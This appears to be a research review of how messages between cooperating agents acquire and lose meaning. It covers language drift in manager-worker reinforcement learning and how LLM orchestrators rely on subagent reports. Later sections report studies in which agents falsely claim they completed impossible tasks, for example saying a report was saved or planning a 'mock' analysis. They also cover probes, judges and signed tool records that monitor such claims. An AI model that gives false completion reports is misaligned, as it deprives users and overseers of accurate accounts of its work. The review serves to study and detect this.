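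A further test starts with the dictionary. For each message m, the researcher writes down the sub-task s_m that it supposedly names, then calculates

Δ_m = p(s_m | do(m)) − p(s_m | do(m′)),

where m′ is a different message. Subtracting the second term removes credit for sub-tasks that the worker would have performed anyway. In the earlier example, where the worker fetched the spare key 90% of the time after A and 20% after B, Δ_A is 0.7. If the dictionary had the meanings reversed, it would be −0.7, although causal influence would still be 0.40 bits. For the worker that goes left after A, Δ_A is 0.92 in the first layout and −0.92 in the second, which exposes the mistake.

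The layouts have to separate meanings that a person might confuse. Moving the key can help show whether a message means "left" or "key", and changing the key's colour can help show whether it means "the yellow thing" or "key". The worker must also be able to do either job. If it has no key, it might fetch one in order to follow B, the message to open the door, and this should not count as disobedience. The person who labels the sub-tasks should not know which message the worker received. Results should be reported separately for each message, because an average can hide a message that fails every time.

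Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Mul and colleagues predicted single moves, and Gazzaev and colleagues predicted answers. Kobayashi and colleagues inserted codes for known subgoals and measured where a robot went, but those codes passed between layers of a network, not between a manager and a worker trained on reward.

If the worker doesn't open the door after receiving B, it may have misread the message, or it may be bad at opening doors. Checking how often it succeeds when the manager itself sends B helps to tell these apart. It also helps to report separately on situations in which the manager would never send B, since the worker has no experience of receiving it there. Passing shows only how the worker responds to this manager's code, and a different manager may use A and B differently. The score also doesn't measure anything else that happens along the way, so a worker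 can pass even if it smashes a crate on its way to the key.

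## Experiments that change partners or training

Researchers can test whether a message means the same thing outside one pair of agents by pairing agents that did not train together. For example, a worker that has learned to go left when it receives A does well with the manager it trained with, but it may fail with a new manager that uses A to mean the key. The result depends largely on how the worker learned to interpret messages, because some kinds of training fix its interpretation and others let it change.

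### What fixes the worker's reading

Ahuja and colleagues (2023) trained a worker on human instructions and then froze it, so the worker and manager could not develop a new code together. They recorded people working in pairs, with one person typing instructions and the other controlling an avatar. The worker learned to imitate the person controlling the avatar. The manager learned after the worker was frozen, partly by imitating the human instructions and partly from reward.

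The manager can still exploit a frozen worker's mistakes. If the worker always responds to "pick up the blue key" by picking up the nearest key, the manager will learn from reward to send that sentence whenever the nearest key is the right one. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that their manager used "Drop it" more often in harder tasks, possibly to correct the worker's errors. They analyzed the number and variety of the manager's instructions, but not how often the worker carried them out.

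In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained a worker with a checker instead of human demonstrations. The worker pushes objects around a simulated scene, and each instruction is a statement about the scene, such as "a red ball is in front of a blue cube". The checker, which can be a program, decides whether the statement is true. The worker receives a reward of 1 when its action makes a false statement true, and 0 otherwise. When the worker fails, the training procedure picks a statement that describes the resulting scene and treats the attempt as a success at that instruction.

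The checker ties the words only loosely to outcomes. The worker can satisfy the statement about the ball and the cube by moving either object, so the instruction doesn't fully describe what the worker does. Taken literally, the formula also rewards a worker for making a true statement false and then true again. Jiang and colleagues trained the manager and worker separately so that one worker could work with several managers, and left joint tuning to future work.

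*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) defines each message's meaning through the worker's reward. In a room with three objects, the manager has three messages, and each makes the worker's reward depend on the worker's distance from a particular object. Only the manager receives the task reward. Unlike in the signalling games, a worker that swaps the messages' meanings loses reward, even if it happens to reach the object the task required.

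In one test, a manager saw the colour of a target and a worker had to find it among coloured landmarks. With 3 landmarks, this arrangement scored −6.63 (closer to 0 is better), about the same as the −6.58 of MADDPG, a method in which both agents share the task reward and train with access to each other's observations and actions. With 12 landmarks, it scored −7.79 and MADDPG scored −15.96. The manager eventually assigned the correct target every time. But a designer has to list the possible subgoals and write the rule that turns messages into rewards. The worker may also face penalties that the manager does not. In another test, a penalty for collisions could keep a worker away from its assigned target when another worker was in the way.

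Removing the worker's reward altogether does not prevent the pair from developing a code. In *Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem*, Barde, Karch and colleagues (2021) gave a builder no reward and no information about the task. An architect knew the task but could only send symbols, which started without meanings. The two learned in turns:

1. The architect sends random symbols, records what the builder does, and learns to predict its responses.
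2. The architect uses these predictions to choose symbols that should lead the builder to the goal.
3. The builder learns to imitate its own behaviour from step 2, starting again from a freshly initialised network.

The restart matters because it erases associations that the architect didn't use. The pairs succeeded more than 80% of the time on all four training tasks, which involved grasping blocks, placing them and lining them up. Pairs trained to place blocks in a larger grid also built unfamiliar six-block shapes 85% of the time. As a control, Barde and colleagues had the architect send random symbols throughout training and gave it an exact model of the builder only for the test. These pairs succeeded 77% of the time at grasping, but much less often on the harder tasks.

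The architect adapts to the builder's existing habits, so the symbols' meanings have no connection to English. The symbols also describe moves rather than subgoals, because the architect sends one at every step. Barde and colleagues suggest penalising the architect for each message, which might encourage symbols with higher-level meanings.

When a manager and worker train jointly on the task reward, all of these supports are absent:

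| Worker's training | What ties a message to behaviour | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human instructions, then frozen | Human examples | The manager exploits the worker's mistakes |
| Reward from a checker | The checker's judgement of the outcome | Several outcomes satisfy one instruction |
| Reward for the manager's subgoal | A preset rule from message to reward | Other costs outweigh the subgoal |
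| Imitation of its own guided behaviour | Habits that the architect has learned to predict | The code has no human meaning |
| Task reward shared with the manager | Only what both agents learned beforehand | Both agents change what the words mean |

### A strategy game with human instructions

MiniRTS let researchers study joint training with a large amount of human language. Hu, Yarats and colleagues (2019) adapted this real-time strategy game in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*. Players gather resources, build an army and attack an opponent, using seven unit types that are each strong against some of the others and weak against the rest.

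Each team paired a human instructor, who wrote orders but could not control any units, with a human executor, who controlled the units and whose job was to carry out the orders rather than try to win. The teams played 5,392 games against rule-based opponents and produced 76,045 pairs of instructions and executions. Over 50,000 of the instructions were unique, and some were fairly complicated, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine". An instruction led to about seven elementary actions on average.

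Hu and colleagues (2019) then trained a manager and a worker to imitate the two roles. The pair won 57.9% of its games against a similar agent that chose actions without instructions, and lost 30.5%. When the worker's network treated each instruction as a single unit instead of reading its words in order, the win rate fell to 49.6%. The worker therefore benefited from the wording, but this doesn't show that it carried out each instruction correctly.

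Both players saw the same parts of the map, and so do the trained agents. The worker can therefore react to an approaching army without an order, just as the worker in the key room can see whether it holds a key without being told.

### What reward did to the words

In 2021, Jacob and colleagues took these imitation-trained agents and trained them further to win. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The manager chose from the 500 most common human instructions, so its sentences stayed grammatical and only their meanings could change.

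In joint training, one manager and one worker learned under one set of rules. In multitask training, one worker served three managers, each playing under different rules about which units do extra damage to which others. The win rates, in percent, were:

| Rules | Imitation only | Joint training | Multitask training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 65.7 | 76.5 |
| Variant G | 11.6 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
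| Variant H | 26.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Variant J | 14.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 |

Both kinds of training helped a lot, and multitask training usually helped more. But the multitask worker played as many games under each of three sets of rules as the jointly trained worker played under one, so it had three times as much practice. When the jointly trained pair had the same amount of practice, it won 86.9% of games under the original rules, compared with 76.5% for the multitask pair.

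Jacob and colleagues sent both workers randomly chosen instructions to find out what the words had come to mean. For cases in which the instruction named a unit to create and the worker trained any unit, they calculated the probability of each type being built after each name. The probabilities of the wrong combinations added up to 2.98 for the jointly trained worker and 1.98 for the multitask worker. If the calculation covered all seven unit types and the probabilities for each name added up to 1, the average chance of getting the wrong unit was 43% after joint training and 28% after multitask training.

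Some of these errors may not be due to drift. Jacob and colleagues give totals for only these two workers, so the imitation-trained worker may already have made many of the same mistakes. The worker also takes its five most recent instructions into account, so a unit that seems wrong could be a response to an earlier order. The test leaves out cases in which the worker trained no unit. Even so, the same test scored both workers by comparing each order directly with what the worker built, so the difference of 1.00 is better evidence about meaning than a difference in win rates.

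"Swordman" drifted more than most words, and the worker often built a spearman instead. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to spearmen being slightly stronger overall, so that a worker that misread the order tended to do better than one that obeyed.

Suppose the worker builds a spearman in a fraction q of the cases in which the manager asks for a swordman. If the team wins 52% of the time with the spearman and 50% with the swordman, its chance of winning is

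0.50 + 0.02q.

The slope is 0.02 for every q, so training on reward increases q even if the worker starts out obeying 95% of the time. Drift in Proposition 1 required a manager that was usually wrong, because misreading a correct order could never raise the reward. In MiniRTS, an order can be a slightly poor choice, and the worker can improve the result by disobeying it.

The manager could get the same benefit and keep the meanings intact by asking for a spearman, but it would earn no extra reward for doing so. Multitask training might help by adding games in which swordmen are the better choice. If swordmen won 53% of games under a second set of rules and spearmen won 50%, the average slope over both tasks would be −0.005, and the worker would learn to obey.

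The explanation is still a hypothesis. In the original rules, the damage multipliers of swordmen and spearmen against the five main fighting units add up to the same total, and swordmen have a large advantage over spearmen. If spearmen are stronger overall, the reason must be something else, perhaps their other attributes or the opponents' strategies. Researchers could test the explanation by making swordmen clearly stronger and checking whether "spearman" drifts towards swordmen.

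### Exchanging the manager

Jacob and colleagues also paired their trained workers with the original manager, which had learned only from people. A worker that had swapped "swordman" and "spearman" could do well with a manager that had made the same swap, but this manager would still use the words in the human way. The win rates under the original rules were:

| Worker's training | With its own manager | With the human-imitating manager | Drop |
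|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 points |
| Multitask | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 points |
| Joint, three times the games | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 points |
| Multitask, three times the games | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 points |

With the standard amount of training, the multitask worker outperformed the jointly trained worker by 12.3 points when paired with the unfamiliar manager. Most of this advantage disappeared when both workers had the same total number of games, with the multitask worker winning 60.7% and the jointly trained worker 59.2%. Jacob and colleagues also tested both workers with managers tuned for three other sets of rules, and the multitask worker led by 2.4 to 4.2 points with equal total practice. These results still favour multitask training, but much of its benefit in the exchange test may come from extra practice.

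The drops are also poor measures of drift. The original pair won 30.3% of its games. Replacing only the worker with the jointly trained one raised this to 48.4%, and replacing the manager as well raised it to 65.7%. The trained worker did far better than the original worker under the same human-like manager, which would be surprising if most words had changed meaning for it. Much of the 17.3-point drop could be due to the old manager's worse strategy.

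A further test shows how much strategy can affect results. Under a set of rules called variant D, the same multitask worker won 88.3% of games with a manager tuned for those rules and 41% with a manager tuned for different ones. The second manager may have used English perfectly well and lost more often because it ordered the wrong army. With a manager that sent random instructions, the worker won 33.2%, so it clearly relied on its orders but could win about a third of its games without sensible ones.

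A fourth pairing, of the jointly trained manager with the original worker, would help show whether joint training improved the manager's strategy or changed the meaning of its words. If the manager had learned to give better orders in ordinary English, the original worker should win more often with it than with the original manager. If its words had changed meaning, the worker should gain less, or do worse. The comparison would be imperfect, because a better strategy may lead the original worker into situations that rarely occurred in the human games.

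An unfamiliar manager can cause the same problem for a trained worker. If the new manager attacks early and the worker's own manager always waited, the worker may handle the attack badly even though it understands every order. This affects the number of wins more than it affects how often each order leads to the unit it names, which is what the random-instruction test counts.

Good results with a new partner are ambiguous too. Suppose two pairs learn separately in the key room, where the key is always on the left, and then exchange managers:

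| How the two pairs behave | After the exchange |
|---|---|
| Both use A for the key and B for the door | Both succeed |
| One uses A for the key, the other uses A for the door | Both fail |
| Both use A for "left" and B for "right" | Both succeed |
| Neither worker uses its messages | Both succeed |

Only the second row reveals a problem. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' agents had this problem because they could understand their partners but not copies of themselves. In the third row, the pairs agree on a meaning that an English reader would get wrong. The same could happen in MiniRTS if the game pushes every jointly trained pair to use "swordman" for spearmen. Using a partner that has learned only from people avoids this, and sending randomly chosen messages can identify workers that ignore the channel.

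### Remedies and what they cost

Freezing one agent to prevent drift also stops it from improving. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this cost in a translation game. One agent translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward depended only on how well the second could predict the correct German. Because human English translations of the same sentences were available, the researchers could measure how far the English had drifted. They used BLEU, the word-overlap score, for both languages:

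| Training | English | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First agent frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and a match with the picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, fluent English and a match with the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on reward alone improved the second agent's German but made the first agent's English much worse. In one run, the first agent used "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, yet in the examples shown, the second agent still correctly produced the German for "child".

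An extra reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability made the English more fluent. But fluent text can still be wrong or incomplete. In one example, the agent described an old man in a jacket but omitted that the jacket was black. Lee and colleagues therefore added a reward for how well the sentence matched a photograph of the scene. With both rewards, the agent mentioned the black jacket, and the researchers saw no cases like "punk".

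These constraints also improved the German, so they didn't reduce task performance in this game. Freezing the first agent lowered the German score by 5.5 points compared with using both constraints. Visual grounding requires a collection of captioned pictures and a model that can match sentences to them. For a manager, the equivalent might be a picture of the intended result, but a picture of a key on the floor wouldn't distinguish "fetch the key" from "leave the key".

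Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to limit drift without additional human data during training. They begin with a student that already knows the language and repeat three steps:

1. Copy the student and its partner, and train the copies on the task for a short time. The copied student becomes the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce messages for many situations, and train the student briefly to imitate them.
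3. Train the student's partner to respond to the student's new messages.

A student with little time to learn tends to pick up regular patterns and miss odd ones, so many of the teacher's peculiar uses of words should disappear. Lu and colleagues tested this on a game with 3,125 objects, each with five properties, and a fixed word for every value of a property. The pretrained agents got about 65% of both the words and the properties right. The new method improved both scores more than ordinary task training did, and more than supervised self-play, which keeps training the agents on the original human examples alongside the task.

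The method takes extra training, which in this game meant 400 steps of imitation and 400 steps in which the partner adapted, after 1,000 steps of task training. It also might not stop a consistent change of meaning. If a teacher always uses "swordman" for spearmen, the student can copy this as easily as any other regular pattern, although what it has already learned would slow the change. These experiments trained the sender by passing error signals back through the message rather than by reinforcement learning, which Lu and colleagues expected to be noisier.

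In a follow-up the same year, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report that supervised self-play can collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning makes the agents worse at predicting human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems, so the combined method needs human examples throughout training.

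Researchers can also change partners during training. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents learned in a population, which made it harder for any one pair to settle on a private code. The whole population's shared language could still drift, however.

More recent work uses language models as a source of human-like messages. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, introduced a method called GLC for agents that communicate in short discrete codes. The researchers first recorded GPT-4 agents doing the same tasks while talking in English. During training, they converted each code into a vector m and compared it with the vector r of the sentence that a GPT-4 agent had sent when it saw the same things and took the same action. The penalty is

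1 − (m · r) / (‖m‖ ‖r‖),

which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A separate training objective encouraged different agents to use similar codes in similar situations.

In one task, three agents had to find a target on a five-by-five grid, each seeing only its own square. They needed 9.13 steps on average with the language penalty and 10.87 without it, and the similarity of their codes to the English sentences was 0.87 and 0.06 respectively. Alignment with English therefore helped the agents with their task. But in a separate comparison, doubling the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 1 slowed them down, from 9.62 steps to 10.21. In a more complex bomb-disposal task, the higher weight gave the better result.

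The main drawback is again the need for examples. In a larger version of the search task, the similarity was 0.83 when the GPT-4 data covered every state, 0.43 when it covered half of them and 0.25 when it covered a quarter. Much of the alignment therefore seems to depend on having an example for the situation in question, although Du and colleagues describe the codes as generalising to situations without examples.

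They also carried out a partner exchange, replacing one of three trained agents with a GPT-4 agent. The average number of steps was:

| Team | Search without sight | Bomb disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Three GLC agents | 7.63 | 18.21 |
| Three GPT-4 agents | 11.47 | 15.96 |
| Two GLC agents and one GPT-4 agent | 14.23 | 18.70 |
| Two agents with unaligned codes and one GPT-4 agent | 17.67 | 20.34 |
| Two agents without messages and one GPT-4 agent | 20.21 | 31.15 |

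The GLC agents worked better with GPT-4 than the alternatives did, but each average comes from only 24 episodes, and the spread is wide (a standard deviation of 7.26 steps for the mixed GLC team in bomb disposal). In the same task, agents trained with LangGround, an older method that aligns messages with English, needed 23.20 steps, more than agents with unaligned codes. A team's speed with a new partner is evidently not a reliable guide to how closely its messages match English.

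In the search task, the mixed GLC team was slower than both uniform teams. The agents might have misunderstood each other or searched in incompatible ways. The translation step could also hide misunderstandings, because software replaced each code with the closest sentence in the GPT-4 recordings. The GPT-4 agent therefore received readable English even when no recorded sentence was a good match.

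The alignment score also uses the GPT-4 agents' sentences as its standard. If a GPT-4 agent wrote that it was moving right and then moved left, a GLC agent that also moved left would get the best score for a code that meant "moving right".

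## Plans and reports written by language-model agents

When the manager and the worker are both language models, they can write to each other in English from the start, though systems like LatentMAS pass numerical caches instead. An observer can compare an English sentence such as "I have the key" with the record of what the agent did, without first having to work out what a message such as A means.

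### How an orchestrator divides a task

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, describe a popular centralised design, in which a single agent collects intermediate results and directs all the others. Developers often call this agent the orchestrator and the others subagents. The work goes round in a loop:

1. The orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a sub-task, such as "fetch the key".
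2. A subagent carries it out with tools, which are programs for jobs such as reading a file or searching the web.
3. The subagent sends back a report, which the orchestrator uses to write the next sub-task or the final answer.

The first message is an instruction and the last is a report, so this subagent can reply, unlike the worker in the key room. A false report can affect later instructions. If the subagent says it has the key when it doesn't, the orchestrator will send it to a door it can't open.

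A language-model agent's record of actions is a log of its tool calls and their results. An agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next with identical input, so developers have to compare several long logs. Yan and colleagues interviewed five developers who debug these agents. The five first compared what information each run had obtained by a given stage, then looked at how the run had obtained it. Yan and colleagues therefore built a tool around "information nodes", which are milestones such as "extracted the database schema". Two runs can reach the same node with different scripts or subagents.

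These nodes are a kind of sub-task label that software proposes from the logs, so testing the reports against them could be circular. If a subagent writes "schema extracted" in the log and the software creates a node from that sentence, the report will match the label even if the extraction failed. The developers also wanted access to the raw logs, which would let them catch this.

### False reports that nobody scripted

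Xu and colleagues studied reports that claim or strongly imply that work was completed when the execution record doesn't support this. They tested three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. Each agent worked alone with tools and reported to a user, so the results concern completion reports in general, not exchanges between an orchestrator and its subagents.

Xu and colleagues made five types of task impossible and four types solvable so that they would not have to judge from long logs whether an agent had completed its task, which is hard. They discarded the few runs in which an agent failed a solvable task, so the outcome of every remaining run was known. For the impossible tasks, people only had to read the final report and decide whether the agent had admitted the problem. If the agent had to count something in a missing file, an answer of −1 was faithful because it signals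 an error, while 0 was unfaithful because it looks like a real count. As a check, GPT-4o-mini labelled 584 of the reports on impossible tasks and agreed with the human labels for 96.6% of them.

In one run, the task was to read a PDF about environmental lawsuits and write a report on three legal trends. The agent could not complete the task as required, but in its final message it reported that it had generated and saved the report.

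| Why the task was impossible | Honest reports | False reports | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program for reading the file was broken | 195 | 162 | 45% |
| The file was readable but lacked the answer | 111 | 243 | 69% |
| The file was irrelevant, with a tempting decoy beside it | 237 | 122 | 34% |
| Search worked but the download failed | 100 | 252 | 72% |
| The file to download did not exist | 196 | 161 | 45% |

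In the dataset, 940 of the 3,210 runs (29%) ended in a false report. The researchers influenced this rate by choosing how many solvable tasks to include and by rerunning impossible tasks to get a more even balance of honest and false reports. The reruns may also have shifted the percentages in the table.

Their later test of a correction method gives a better idea of how often false reports occur. It compared three versions of the agents' general instructions. The "pressure" version contained the rule "Don't give up! You're in charge of solving the task", which came with the software framework and so represents an ordinary setting. The neutral version left the rule out, and the honesty version replaced it with an instruction to report anything the agent couldn't verify.

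| Model | Pressure | Neutral | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 73.6% | 33.1% |

These rates must refer to the impossible tasks, since solvable ones make up 45% of the dataset and always count as faithful. Asking for honesty helped a lot, but 33% to 38% of the reports were still false. Xu and colleagues caused the failures by breaking tools and withholding files, but didn't tell the agents to hide the failures. An agent whose tasks are mostly solvable would have a much lower overall rate of false reports, and larger models might behave differently. The researchers avoid the word "deception" because a mismatch between a report and a log doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive.

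### Detecting false reports from internal activations

Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its report would be false. Each probe combined the activations from the first step, a weighted average of those from the last few steps before the report, and those from the reporting step. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best language-model judge of each agent's work.

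The mix of tasks makes these scores look better than they are. Suppose a probe can tell impossible tasks from solvable ones but knows nothing about honesty. It would rank every false report above all 1,431 successes and do no better than chance against the 839 honest reports of failure. Its AUC would be

(1,431 + 0.5 × 839) / 2,270 = 0.82.

The real probes did better than this. If the test runs had the same mix as the whole dataset, the probes' scores imply an AUC of at least 0.74 to 0.83 on the impossible tasks alone. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the coming report, though less than the headline figures suggest. The probes also gave unfaithful runs higher risk scores before the agent wrote its report, but some of that difference could again come from detecting impossible tasks.

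The researchers used the probe to trigger corrections. The agent had to review its evidence before continuing when the risk score exceeded 0.5, and before submitting a risky final report. With the pressure instructions, false reports fell from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma3-12B and from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B. Combining the reviews with the honesty instructions lowered the rates to 14.0% and 9.8%. Across all settings, the average reduction was 40.6 percentage points.

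### Reasoning as a message to oneself

These agents also write reasoning before each action, which becomes part of the input for the next step. It works like a message from the agent to itself, and a monitor can read it too.

An agent's thoughts sometimes include information that its report would leave out. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to download and analyse a memorandum but never obtained the file. Its last output was a thought that it would proceed by "creating a mock policy response". Xu and colleagues excluded this run because the agent never turned the thought into a report, but anyone reading the thought would have known that the agent was going to invent the analysis.

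A monitor can't rely on such admissions. Sullivan and Koller found that training on reward made the reasoning of two of their three models harder for other models to use. Foutter and colleagues showed that even reasoning that matches an action may not have produced it. The people labelling the runs in Xu and colleagues' study judged only the final reports, so the results don't show how many false reports a reader of the reasoning would have caught.

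### Faults that researchers put into messages

A subagent's accurate report can also be damaged before it reaches the orchestrator. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between language-model agents in 100 tasks, such as using shopping websites and repairing software. Of the runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed. Work continued with no immediate sign of trouble in 20.7% of 8,335 failures that had complete records of whether the system had detected the problem.

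| Injected fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Some required evidence removed | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered in place of a new one | 10.0% |
| Request for work never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence never delivered, or delivered too late | 0% |

A missing message tends to stop the work or cause an error, while an incomplete one can look normal. In one run, three required pieces of evidence were lost from a worker's message, and the agent checking it accepted what was left. The final answer was still correct, but the run counted as a failure because its evidence was incomplete. The failure rates can therefore include runs with correct answers.

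Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements of agents. In the first, a supervisor assigns the work and checks the evidence that comes back, much like an orchestrator with a subagent. In the second, agents pass messages along a chain. The third adds a second route to the chain that takes the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision. In the first two arrangements, about 97% of the runs that succeeded without a fault failed when there was one, compared with 37% to 62% in the third, depending on the model.

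Most of the failures that the second route prevented were obvious ones. In a matched comparison, silent failures made up 17.6% of all runs with the chain and 16.6% with the extra route. Because other failures became much rarer, silent ones rose from 18.6% to 51.6% of all failures. The second route also carried a copy of the message made before the researchers damaged it. In a smaller test where they damaged the evidence on every route, none of the 18 runs succeeded.

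Success also didn't mean that agents had received the right information. In another test with the extra route, every run with a fault succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Similarly, the worker in the key room does its job whatever the manager sends.

**Unreliable colleagues.** In Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, the message arrives intact but doesn't properly answer the question. A main agent has to decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a list of conditions, and then calculate a figure for that candidate. The necessary facts are in other agents' private records, so it has to question them. One of these agents gives a faulty first response. It may describe the wrong situation, leave out a detail or not reply at all, but the right follow-up will obtain the correct facts. The researchers ran 1,000 tasks in each condition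 with 13 models, including these five:

| Main agent | Reliable replies | Wrong situation | Detail missing | No first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |

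A reply can be true but about the wrong situation. For example, it might correctly give the result of an April security clearance when the question was about March. The main agent therefore has to check whether the reply answers the question as well as whether it is true.

Most models did well when they got no reply, but many accepted a plausible reply about the wrong month. After such a reply, GPT-5.6 Sol asked again in only 46.6% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 90.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 13.3%. These rates are very close to the models' accuracy, which suggests that the models failed mainly because they didn't ask again. In a further test with six models, Huang and colleagues told the main agent exactly how to correct the problem. Four models then did nearly as well as with reliable replies, but two still did far worse, so failing to ask again can't be the whole explanation.

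Neither study measures how often such faults happen in ordinary use, because Zhou and colleagues chose which messages to damage and Huang and colleagues wrote the rules for the faulty replies. The 20.7% figure would change with a different mix of faults. The researchers did not script the other agents' responses, such as accepting incomplete evidence or failing to ask about March. In Xu and colleagues' study, the false reports themselves were unscripted, so its rates are better evidence about what agents write when a task goes wrong.

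### Checking reports against tool records

One way to check a report is to give another model both the report and the log. Xu and colleagues tried this with two judge models and found that the full log didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved, for example from an AUC of 0.76 to 0.84 on Qwen3-14B's runs. But on Qwen3-8B's runs, GPT-4o-mini's AUC fell from 0.79 with only the final answer to 0.72 with the full log. Xu and colleagues suspect that errors, drafts and irrelevant reasoning in the log distracted the judges. Giving them only the last 30% of the log often worked slightly better.

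A log is also poor evidence if the agent can write what it likes in it. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes "proof-carrying messages", which attach records that the sender can't alter:

1. The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which records them in a log. For important calls, another program runs the tool and records the result.
2. When the agent makes a claim in a message, it attaches the relevant records, with cryptographic proof that they come from that log.
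3. The receiving agent's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own account of a result can never be proven.

The first version covers four claims: that a test command passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file.

The rules have to be precise because agents name their own calls. Suppose an agent names a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", and a person, Alice, approves it. The agent can then truthfully state that Alice approved "refund-81-approved", and another agent might pay the refund. An early draft of the protocol would have marked this claim as proven. The current version links the approval to the action Alice saw, and can check that this action matches the request in the message.

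Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, including 712 false ones of 16 types. The protocol rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Checking only the signature on each message would have let 643 through, because a valid signature shows where a message came from, not whether it is true. The protocol missed two of the four targets set in advance. The first was to accept no false messages, and the second was to prove at least 99% of the honest claims with proper evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims. In the other two cases, the agent had reached a website that returned a "page not found" error, which the rules treated as a failed call.

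Ghosh both designed and tested the protocol, and built most of the false messages by editing real ones. In the first round of testing, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 false messages, which exposed three flaws. Ghosh fixed the flaws and tested the protocol again on a slightly larger set. The final 1.4% error rate was therefore measured partly on examples that had helped to improve the protocol, and it may be higher for new kinds of false messages.

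All 10 accepted messages relied on outdated evidence. In five of them, the sender attached a genuine record of tests passing, but someone had later changed the code and the tests had then failed. The record could not show whether anything had changed since the tests passed. Ghosh suggests that receivers reject evidence above a certain age, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

A record can also prove a claim that means less than a reader assumes. Some test commands can select no tests and still finish without an error, so the record would prove that "the tests passed" although nothing was tested. Similarly, if the agent with the PDF about lawsuits had saved a report, a record could prove that the file exists and what it contains, but not that the legal trends came from the PDF.

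Tool records would be most useful for some of Xu and colleagues' impossible tasks. When a file reader is broken or a download fails, the log shows an error, and a simple program could compare that log with the agent's report. But when a file opens normally and lacks the answer, the log shows a success. Agents gave false reports in 69% of those runs, and someone has to read the file and judge whether it supports the answer to catch them.

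Senders also choose which records to attach. A worker could prove that it fetched the key but leave out the record of smashing a crate. A monitor with access to the whole log could find the omitted record if the signer or another system recorded the action.

After an incident, messages can show investigators what one agent told another, and when, but not that an action took place or that the receiver acted because of the message. Zhou and colleagues could tell where the three pieces of evidence had disappeared because their software kept each message both as sent and as delivered. With only the delivered copy, an investigator would have seen the checking agent accept incomplete evidence, but couldn't have told whether the worker left out the missing pieces or the channel lost them.
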